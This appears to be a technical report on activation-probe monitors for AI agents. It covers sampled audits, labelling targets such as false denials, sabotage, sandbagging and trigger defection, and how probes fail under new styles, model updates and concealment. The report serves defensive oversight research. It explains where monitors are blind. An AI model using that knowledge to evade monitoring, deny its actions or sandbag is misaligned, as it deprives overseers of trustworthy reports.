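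The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If each request has 2,000 tokens, rerunning 3,000 requests through the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 8.4 × 10^17 operations. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second could do this in 14 minutes at full efficiency. Real checks would take longer, particularly if ordinary processors had to reproduce a GPU's rounding. Each party would also have to repeat the checks.

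Like AFTUNE's random checks, this sampling would probably miss a single act of sabotage. If the operator serves ten million requests a day, 3,000 checks cover 0.03% of them, so this probe has a 0.015% chance of catching a single harmful request. Any alarm would also come after the model has acted, whereas a probe running alongside the model could raise it partway through an answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs also look more practical when the verifier needs only a sample. Cankaya cites a system that proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one GPU. That is far quicker than the 15 minutes per token that Jin and colleagues cite for a model of the same size. At 803 seconds per pass, about 28 GPUs could prove 3,000 such passes a day. These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

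Cankaya calls his paper a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. The system needs guards, sealed cabling and defences against hidden communication, and the parties still have to decide whether a mismatch is cheating or a malfunction. All of this is probably excessive for an AI company answering to its own country's regulator.

In a simpler combination, the enclave could score every request and an auditor could rerun a random sample on its own computers. If an operator used a stolen key to forge scores, rerunning those requests would produce different scores. An operator that forged 1% of the records would have a 95% chance of being caught within 300 checks, even if the probe were a poor detector, because the auditor would only be checking whether the two scores match.

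## Choosing what to detect and training the probe

An auditor can rerun a request to check that the probe's score was computed correctly, but this doesn't show that the probe detects the intended behaviour. The probe learns what to detect from the labels on its training examples. "Deception" is too vague a label because it covers several kinds of behaviour, and a probe trained on one may miss the others.

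### Five targets and their labels

Suppose a software company asks an AI agent to repair a failing test. The agent could delete the test and claim to have fixed the bug, which is a false statement. It could delete the test and report that no tests are failing, which is true but misleading. It could hide a security hole in the repair, which is sabotage. It could rewrite the company's server settings, which is outside its task. Or it could work honestly until a certain customer's name appears in the code and then do damage, which is defection on a trigger.

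Stated falsehoods have the best labels. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes is false, and accepts three kinds of evidence about belief. The transcript may contain the evidence, for example in a tool result showing that the agent deleted the test. The model may give one answer to a neutral question and another under pressure. The model's training may also have required it to learn the fact. *Telling FIBS* calls a falsehood "contextual" if the transcript alone reveals it, and "introspective" if the label depends on knowing the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because one set of labels works for every model.

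Intent to mislead has no comparable label, because a transcript doesn't show why the model chose its words. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave out deceptive intent and misleading true statements. As a substitute, researchers usually instruct a model to deceive and label whatever it writes next as deceptive. The label then records which instruction the model received, so researchers have to assume that a model deceiving on its own initiative would have similar activations.

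Sabotage leaves more evidence, because a judge can examine the agent's actions. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, then label each step by the task it serves. Many steps have been labeled this way, but they come from agents that were instructed to do the harmful task.

Labelling an action as outside the assigned task requires a written account of what the task allowed. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) builds one, called an Intent Profile, from what the organisation and the developer wanted the agent to do. Comparing actions with this profile catches those that serve a user's request but exceed the agent's purpose, though it doesn't explain why the agent took them.

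*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to label why an agent oversteps its authorisation. For 600 runs in which an agent had done so, three language models judged whether its first unauthorised step advanced the assigned task. They said yes in 97.4% of cases. The judges agreed 92.4% of the time, but because they nearly always said yes, guessing at the same rates would have produced about 92% agreement anyway. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.045. A different statistic, less sensitive to lopsided answers, gave 0.921, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong, but there were too few steps that didn't advance the task to show whether they could recognise one. The paper says its labels are not evidence of hidden intent, and they couldn't be used to train a probe to separate an overeager agent from one with its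 own aims.

Training a probe to detect defection on a trigger requires labels for both the trigger and the behaviour that follows. Usually only someone who installed the trigger has both sets of labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, as an early success for probes. Nobody has equivalent labels for a model that picked up a trigger by accident or through an attack on its training data.

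### Training a probe

In February 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a recipe for training a probe to detect deception, which later work has built on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Apollo's researchers take a simple factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the reply is identical, any difference in its activations comes from the instruction. They also drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the sentence turns out to be true.

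The next step is to fit the weights. For each example, the computer calculates the probe's score, converts it to a number p between 0 and 1, and compares p with the label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. It then adjusts the weights:

new w = w + η(y − p)h.

The constant b changes by η(y − p), where η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each step. In the three-number example used earlier, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) scored 0.6, which gives p ≈ 0.65. If the label is 1 and η is 0.1, the weights move from (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) to about (0.87, 0.26, −0.38) and the constant from −0.5 to about −0.46. The same activation now scores about 0.82, and p rises to 0.69. The larger the error, the more the weights move. The computer repeats this over all the examples until the errors on a separate set of examples stop shrinking.

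Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Natarajan and colleagues tried three layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and the choice explained only 2.7% of the variation in their probes' performance. Other teams use several layers at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, and the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer. Reading more layers adds little overhead on a confidential GPU, but a separate enclave would need a copy of each extra layer's activations.

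Apollo's probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It also raised false alarms on fiction and role play, so it may have partly learned to recognise pretending.

### Combining thousands of token scores

The choice between averaging the token scores and taking the highest matters most in long texts. Suppose three adjacent tokens in a 100-token prompt score 3 each, the other 97 score −1, and the alarm threshold is zero. The maximum, 3, triggers the alarm, but the mean, (9 − 97)/100 = −0.88, does not.

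Attention is a compromise between the two. The probe learns a second set of weights that gives each token an importance a, and each token's score counts in proportion to e^a. If the three suspicious tokens have an importance of 4 and the rest 0, each of the three counts as much as 54.6 ordinary tokens. The weighted average is about 1.5, which triggers the alarm. But if the same three tokens appear among 10,000, the average falls to −0.94, because the 9,997 harmless tokens outweigh them.

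The maximum is still 3, however long the prompt gets. Its weakness is false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above zero, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens.

Google DeepMind ran into both problems while developing probes for its Gemini models. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, many close to a million tokens. In the attack prompts, a harmful cybersecurity request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

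| How the probe combined tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, with 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in the training data | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The windowed design averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. In the example, the window holding all three suspicious tokens scores about 2.8, however long the prompt is. A lone harmless token that scores 3 and has ordinary importance raises its window's score only to −0.6. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive.

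A probe that works very well on short conversations could therefore be almost useless on an agent that reads an entire code repository, even with the same weights.

### Whether one probe can detect every kind of deception

In February 2026, Natarajan and colleagues from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute published results from 2,000 probes they had trained with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. In a smaller check on Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%.

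The researchers then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, evasion and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. With Apollo's original wording, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though they chose after seeing the results.

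The probe that used the original wording scored 0.374 on one dataset in which models lie about known facts under pressure. This was worse than guessing, because the probe tended to score honest answers above lies. A probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the original probe flagged a model playing a Boeing spokesperson when it gave a truthful answer that hurt the company. The probe may have been reacting to the model stepping out of its role.

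The paper concludes that organisations should choose a specific threat and train a probe for it. The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers created new test sets for each type, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Many of the 16 probes also gave similar scores, so they probably share a few signals. The probes were linear and trained on about 200 simple facts, and nearly all the tests used a single 9-billion-parameter model in ordinary conversation.

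### Telling FIBS: more data and a direct question

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026 by researchers at FAR.AI, takes the opposite approach. The team collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and used 152,980 of them to train general probes to detect when a model knowingly says something false. Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The data pairs both honest and dishonest answers with both honest and dishonest replies, so a probe can't succeed just by noticing that something earlier was false. In an independent check, Claude Fable 5 estimated that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

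The team trained four kinds of probe on each of nine open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers, and the second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The third, an "early-fusion covariance" (EFC) probe, also uses the way activations vary together across tokens and layers. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that processes activations across both tokens and layers. For Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe has 7.3 million weights, or about 15 MB at 16-bit precision. That fits easily on a GPU but is about 900 times the size of the 16 KB linear probe that might fit into an accelerator's circuits.

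To monitor an agent, the system copies the transcript after each tool call and adds a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It inserts "No." as the model's reply and scores the activations, then does the same with "Yes." and takes the difference between the two scores. This cancels some of the bias from the surrounding text. Asking a question also turns many kinds of misconduct into a single target, a false denial, which is probably one reason a general probe works here when Natarajan's did not.

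Asking the question requires the monitored model to process two short extra exchanges per step, so the probe's activations now take extra computation. The probe scores activations from a rereading of the transcript rather than the computation that chose the action, and for Qwen and Nemotron models the rereading leaves out the agent's earlier reasoning. For binding, the enclave would have to show that the copied transcript matches the real one, and the detector package would have to include the exact question and replies.

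### How the probes compared with text monitors

The main tests used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks in which some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden harmful goal. SHADE-Arena supplied 700 runs per model across 14 scenarios, and half of the runs were honest. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's messages and tool calls but not its private reasoning.

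On Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. In BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These margins look trivial, but AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms to use. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps in BashArena, the detection rates were much further apart:

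| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text | The agent's own model reading the text | EFC probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | No usable threshold | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, the axial and EFC probes reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the small neural networks and 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. On the other large models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. Performance was still improving with more training data at the full 153,000 examples. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

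Some details of the comparison favour the probes. The text monitors couldn't read the agents' system prompts, which contained the hidden goal. If the activations came from a context that still included the goal, part of the probes' lead may come from information the monitors never received. Safety filters also blocked many of the commercial monitors' requests. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the harmful steps in one SHADE-Arena test, so the results don't show how well the strongest text monitors would do without those filters.

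The labels are also imperfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the first step in each run that served the hidden goal, and every later step counted as harmful, even if it was innocent. The same judge would have kept about 97% of its SHADE-Arena labels if it had seen the agent's reasoning. The labels are good enough to compare detectors, but the detection rates above are shares of steps, not the chance of catching an attack.

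### Detecting lies that the text doesn't reveal

Earlier research left open whether probes could detect anything that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this in three ways.

In the first experiment, researchers found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The axial probe separated true replies from false ones almost perfectly for all the Qwen models except the smallest.

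The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

The third used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and true from another. The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last, which had learned to underperform in mathematics. The researchers argue that this version may not have believed it had the goal when asked, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

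These results are the best evidence so far that access to a model's internals reveals lies its text does not, but they don't prove that a probe is necessary. The researchers also tried a simpler measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the conduct. Across the eight hidden-goal models, its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. It also did about as well in the hint test on most Qwen models. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probe detected more than this measure at a 1% false alarm rate. An enclave that runs the model could record those probabilities as easily as a probe's score, so an approver should ask for both.

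A model could look honest if it is tested while its trigger is absent, as one of the eight models shows. The researchers trained this model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. On enterprise accounts, the probe caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. On free accounts, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may not believe it has the goal.

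### What companies use probes for today

The two most detailed accounts from production concern users who misuse a model, not models that work against their operators. Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its paper studies only users' inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers both users' messages and Claude's replies, and aims to detect jailbreaks that elicit harmful help. In both cases someone can judge the text without knowing what the model believes, which makes labelling much easier.

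Anthropic's researchers trained their probe on Claude Sonnet 4. A larger text classifier labelled each exchange with a probability of being harmful, and the probe learned to imitate that classifier with much less compute. Using more than about a quarter of the available data gave no improvement. In *Telling FIBS*, extra data kept helping, perhaps because lying takes more varied forms than the misuse Anthropic wanted to catch.

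When Google DeepMind chose its thresholds, it weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. It also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set. This helped a little, but changing the design helped over 13 times as much. Google says the work informed probes it now runs in Gemini products.

### Using a cheap probe to call a costlier check

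Both companies use a cascade, in which a probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe clears anything that scores below a lower threshold, flags anything above an upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

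In Anthropic's version, the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate text classifier. According to the United Nations University summary *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, and its score carries 55% of the weight in the final decision. The complete system needs about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's baseline classifier and, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attempting attacks and found the system strongly protective.

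If checking an exchange takes as much computation as producing it, checking every exchange doubles the total computation, while checking 5.5% of them adds 5.5%. The second check also reduces false alarms. If the probe sends 5% of harmless exchanges to the second check, which wrongly flags 1% of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges end in an alarm.

However, the cascade misses more harmful exchanges than the probe alone. If the probe sends 90% of harmful exchanges to the second check, and the second check catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. The second check only receives exchanges the probe flags, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

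When the probe runs in an enclave, the second check needs the same protection. If it ran on an ordinary server, the operator could make it clear every case while the probe's signed records stayed genuine. But protecting the second check means adding a language model to the protected system, which loses some of the simplicity that makes a linear probe attractive. A compromise is to sign the probe's score and the second verdict separately, so that an auditor can look for high scores followed by an unexplained "harmless" verdict.

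### Evidence on off-task intent

Published probes can detect some work outside the assigned task, but none has been shown to detect an agent's own intention to do it. The SHADE-Arena and BashArena results come closest because one of the questions is directly about actions the user didn't request, but those agents were instructed to do the extra work.

Other probes are meant to detect agents that outside text has diverted from their goals. According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, TaskTracker compares a model's activations before and after it reads untrusted material, and its linear probes also detect kinds of attack absent from their training data. TaskTracker detects changes caused by an attacker, and *Intent-Aware Protection* treats goal drift without an attacker as a separate line of research. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a study in which near-perfect AUROC came from incidental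 features of the test data and had little to do with malicious content.

*The cognitive companion* (2026) tested a probe for detecting deteriorating reasoning in agents. Its best AUROC, 0.840, came from 35 examples with approximate labels, which is too little evidence to support claims about deployment, according to the paper. Detecting poor reasoning is also a different problem from detecting an undisclosed aim.

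### Which detectors are ready to fix in an enclave

A probe locked inside an enclave is slow to correct, because any change to its target, the layer it reads or its weights needs new approval. Locking a probe in this way makes most sense for targets that people can define in writing and label consistently.

Misuse in a named area, such as cyberattacks, meets that standard now. Companies already run probes for it on real traffic, and independent experts can review the labels. False denials about an agent's actions are the next best candidate. The *Telling FIBS* probes are strong enough for an attested trial on the models they were tested on, provided an alarm leads to a second check rather than an automatic shutdown. The same trial could cover sabotage, but the evidence so far covers only sabotage that the model was instructed to commit.

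Probes for intent to mislead, off-task intent and defection on an unknown trigger aren't ready for approval because nobody has labels for these properties. Researchers can run experimental versions alongside the approved probe and keep the scores for study. The detector package should name the property its tests measured, such as "false denial of unrequested actions", so that a regulator knows what an alarm means. Calling that property "deception" would greatly overstate what the probe can detect.

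## Testing whether the probe fails on new data, changed models and concealment

A probe can separate honest from deceptive examples almost perfectly by detecting something that accompanied deception in its training data, such as a certain tone or an instruction to lie. It will do well on similar examples but fail when that cue is absent, and the enclave will sign its scores in both cases. An approver can test for this weakness by changing one thing at a time: the topic and style of the text, the reason the model deceives, the model itself, and the pressure on the model to avoid detection.

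### New topics and new styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, without retraining the probes.

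| Parameters | Average AUROC over eight styles | Worst and best style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.652 | 0.499–0.820 |
| 4 billion | 0.759 | 0.542–0.865 |
| 12 billion | 0.609 | 0.566–0.672 |
| 27 billion | 0.485 | 0.429–0.544 |

The largest model's probe did no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probes had learned. A user could cause this failure without intending to attack the monitor, for example by asking for an answer in pirate speech.

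Kumar next added four of the styles to the training data for the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. These results only partly support Kumar's conclusion that the weakness came from narrow training data, because Kumar also moved the larger model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.921 on the unseen styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Most of the larger model's improvement therefore seems to come from the change of layer, and the rest from the varied data.

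Layer 27 had looked best on plain answers, so an approver should compare layers on varied text before choosing one for the detector package. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly mattered, but they tested only three layers of a smaller model.

Probes perform worse on new kinds of deception than on new styles. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on false factual answers scored 0.460 on deceptive role play. It scored 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

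When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role play in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most, and searched for the components that worked best on each new test.

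Between 8 and 15 components were enough for the probe to transfer. A probe still trained on role play but using only those components scored 0.929 on the harder insider trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set.

The search used labelled examples from the new tests, which an approver wouldn't have for a kind of deception nobody has seen. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that doesn't need them. A language model described each component and rated how widely it would apply, and they kept the 19 components with the top rating. The score rose to 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. The study covers one small model and one training set, and its sandbagging probe was still weak.

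### Deception that nobody asked for

A probe trained on instructed deception may detect only the instruction, and Kumar found evidence of this. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer. The probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both cases. Such a probe might still help detect that a model is working under deceptive instructions, but it could miss an agent that deceives on its own initiative, because there would be no such instruction to detect.

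The UK AI Security Institute studied a similar problem, sandbagging. Bloom and Cooney presented its first results in July 2025 in *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*. The team told Llama 3.1 8B to underperform on fairly simple, mostly multiple-choice tests. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements worked well throughout, while a text monitor got worse as the questions got harder.

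The team then gave Llama 3.3 70B hacking exercises that required tool use. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99, far above the text monitor's 0.74. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the better probe method caught 88% of the sandbagged attempts and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. But it caught 15 of only 17 sandbagged attempts, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 66% to 97%.

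One reason for the decline on harder tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control*, is that models make more honest mistakes on them, which the probe can confuse with deliberate ones. Accuracy also fell when the larger model did simple tasks, and the team didn't yet know why. Detection at a low false alarm rate dropped markedly when the team trained models to underperform instead of just asking them to.

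Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) followed this with a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to sandbag, and another team had to identify the sandbagging models. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the second team classified only one of the five correctly with text monitors and deception probes, and two once it could also fine-tune the models. The probes flagged one of the sandbagging models, but habits unrelated to sandbagging also triggered them.

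The AI Security Institute concluded that probes were useful but "can be fragile and easily confused". It also noted that real sandbagging might be easier to catch, because a model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which the tested models didn't do.

Staged tests are also limited because they look staged. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use. It classified 100% of the prompts in a standard insider trading dataset as tests, along with 94% in a sandbagging dataset and 81% in a role-play dataset. The probe had an AUROC of only 0.816 on its own benchmark, so some of these classifications are probably wrong. Still, a deception probe that does well on such datasets may depend on how the model represents a test. Approvers should therefore add examples from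 ordinary work, such as real coding sessions in which the agent misreported what it had done.

### A probe that reads backwards

A developer with a well-behaved model may have only honest examples to train a probe on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe trained this way can rank falsehoods above truths. In the experiment, the model has a secret number, either 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true number and a rival the false one.

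| Speaker | Secret number | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer trains a probe to read the secret number, using only conversations with allies. The true number and the required answer are always the same in these conversations, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is A, its AUROC for the required answer is exactly 1 − A.

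Jayabahu rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for lying to rivals until it did so every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

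Probes trained on allies did not fail this way in two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer, where they scored 0.815 and 0.969. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by reversing the scores, because the honest examples don't show whether the scores need reversing.

Besides separating the truth from the required answer, the mixed training data contained about twice as many examples and included labelled conversations with rivals, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, a Gemma model with instructions to deceive had to work out the number, and a mixed probe still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers. However, no model learned through rewards to deceive reliably in that version, so the experiment only partly resembles the case of an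 agent that hides a conclusion it has reached itself.

### Why every model update calls for a new test

The hash in an attestation changes whenever the model's weights do, but it doesn't show whether the probe still works. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes still work after updates to two small open-weight models. Duan trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models and reran the unchanged probes, making 2,520 comparisons in total.

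| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers at lower precision) | 0.8–3.3% | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

How often probes failed also depended on the property they detected. Probes for personal information had a large drop in AUROC in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for probes that detect whether the model would refuse a request. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so in most cases the signal was still present but had moved. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization.

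In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model on refusals degraded ordinary probes trained before the change, while quantization alone had no comparable effect. Probes that measured each activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples degraded less. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes retrained on successive versions of OLMo 3 had lower error after the model's later training than before it.

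AUROC can miss a failure that matters more in practice. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful cases still rank above harmless ones and the AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless cases now pass the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in probes for harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then moved the probe and threshold unchanged to the next public version of the model. Two updates to Mistral 7B had the largest effects:

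| | Base model to first instruction-following version | First to second instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate per prompt** | 1.01% to 15.12% | About 1% to 0.06% |
| **Detection rate** | 40% to 79% | 74% to 37% |
| **AUROC** | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

Across 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. All 18 would have passed Duan's AUROC criteria. Four late training steps in two other model families changed the false alarm rate by less than a quarter.

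Both papers describe repairs that need no new labels. Duan runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that converts the new activations into the old form, so that the original probe works on them. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 stale probes he tried it on. When Shire and Kim tried similar maps, AUROC stayed high, but with one type of map the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

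Recomputing the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better, bringing the false alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons with a reported rate. It doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the first Mistral update, the detection rate with the recomputed threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before the update. Either repair changes the detector package, so the approver has to sign it again.

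Retraining the probe after each update can introduce a fault. Jayabahu compared a fixed probe with newly trained ones while changing only the model's system prompt. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on honest examples, but with rivals the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. An approver should test the old and new probes side by side on both deceptive and honest examples.

The model's settings can matter as much as its weights. The Mistral update that halved detection also changed two settings that affect how the model handles long texts, and Shire and Kim didn't separate the effect of those settings from that of the new weights. Changes to the model's configuration or standard system prompt should therefore also trigger a retest.

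The automated part of a retest takes little computing time. Running 5,000 stored prompts of 500 tokens each through the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples requires 3.5 × 10^17 operations, or about six minutes on a GPU running at its full 10^15 operations per second. Collecting new examples of deception takes far longer, but the approver can reserve that for major updates.

### What concealment means for tamper resistance

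Kumar's review of earlier work notes that researchers have also made models that hide such signals from probes while still deceiving. An enclave can't prevent this and will sign the misleading score as it would any other.

"Tamper-resistant" therefore fairly describes the probe's code, settings and arithmetic, but not its verdict. A low score might come from an honest model, an outdated probe or a model that conceals its deception, and the record looks the same in each case.

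The second Mistral update could make the records misleading even if nobody concealed anything. If an operator handles a million harmless requests a day and the probe's false alarm rate starts at 1%, an auditor would see about 10,000 false alarms a day before the update and fewer than 600 afterwards. The auditor might think the model or the monitor had improved, when the probe had lost half its ability to detect harmful requests.

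The enclave can also keep an outdated probe in use for longer, because a locked probe is slow to correct. The better the hardware resists tampering, the more the system depends on quick retesting. Approving each detector package only for listed models reduces this risk, but a listed model could still conceal its deception. The verifier needs evidence from outside the probe to catch that, such as text monitors, logs of what the agent did and investigations of past incidents.

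### How much the defences help

The evidence is strongest for varying the training data. Adding styles helped in Kumar's experiments, and including examples of both honest and deceptive behaviour helped in Jayabahu's. But developers can add only the variations they think of. Someone has to keep a few styles, topics and kinds of deception out of training so that the approver has something new to test on.

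Using several probes helps if they fail in different circumstances. Kumar favours this approach because probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another. But probes trained on the same examples may all lose accuracy together, and Duan found that different kinds of fine-tuning tended to break probes for the same combinations of property and layer. The probes should therefore differ in both their training data and the layers they read. More probes also mean more false alarms if any one of them can raise the alarm. If five independent probes each flag 1% of harmless cases, about 4.9% of harmless cases will trigger at least one.

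Another common proposal is never to use a probe's scores to train the model, since training could reward the model for appearing harmless to the probe instead of behaving well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues against an absolute ban. It reports fine-tuning experiments that used probe scores to discourage harmful behaviour. With fixed probes, harmfulness stopped falling while it was still high, but it fell significantly when the probes were repeatedly retrained.

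The result doesn't help an approved monitor much, because the approver has deliberately fixed its probe. A developer who wants to train with probes should use separate ones and keep the approved probe out of training. The developer also shouldn't use the approved probe to pick the model version that sets off the fewest alarms.

Even a strict ban on using the probe in training wouldn't be enough to keep it working. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376 after reward training that never used the probe. A probe can stop working without the model hiding anything, even if FAR.AI is right to expect that models will have trouble hiding from probes during ordinary training. Keeping the probe's weights secret makes deliberate evasion harder but doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

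### A test list for approvers

No published standard appears to specify what tests an activation monitor must pass. In the list below, the AUROC limits come from Duan, and the limits on changes in the false alarm rate come from Shire and Kim. The other limits are starting points that an approver could tighten for a dangerous use. A result between pass and fail should lead to a narrower claim about what the package detects, or about which models and tasks it covers.

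The tests need enough examples to give reliable results. With 200 harmless prompts and a 1% false alarm rate, an approver would expect two alarms and couldn't tell a doubled rate from chance. Shire and Kim set their thresholds on 1,000 to 5,000 harmless prompts. They also kept 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each category they tracked, because measuring a fall in detection requires harmful prompts.

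| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
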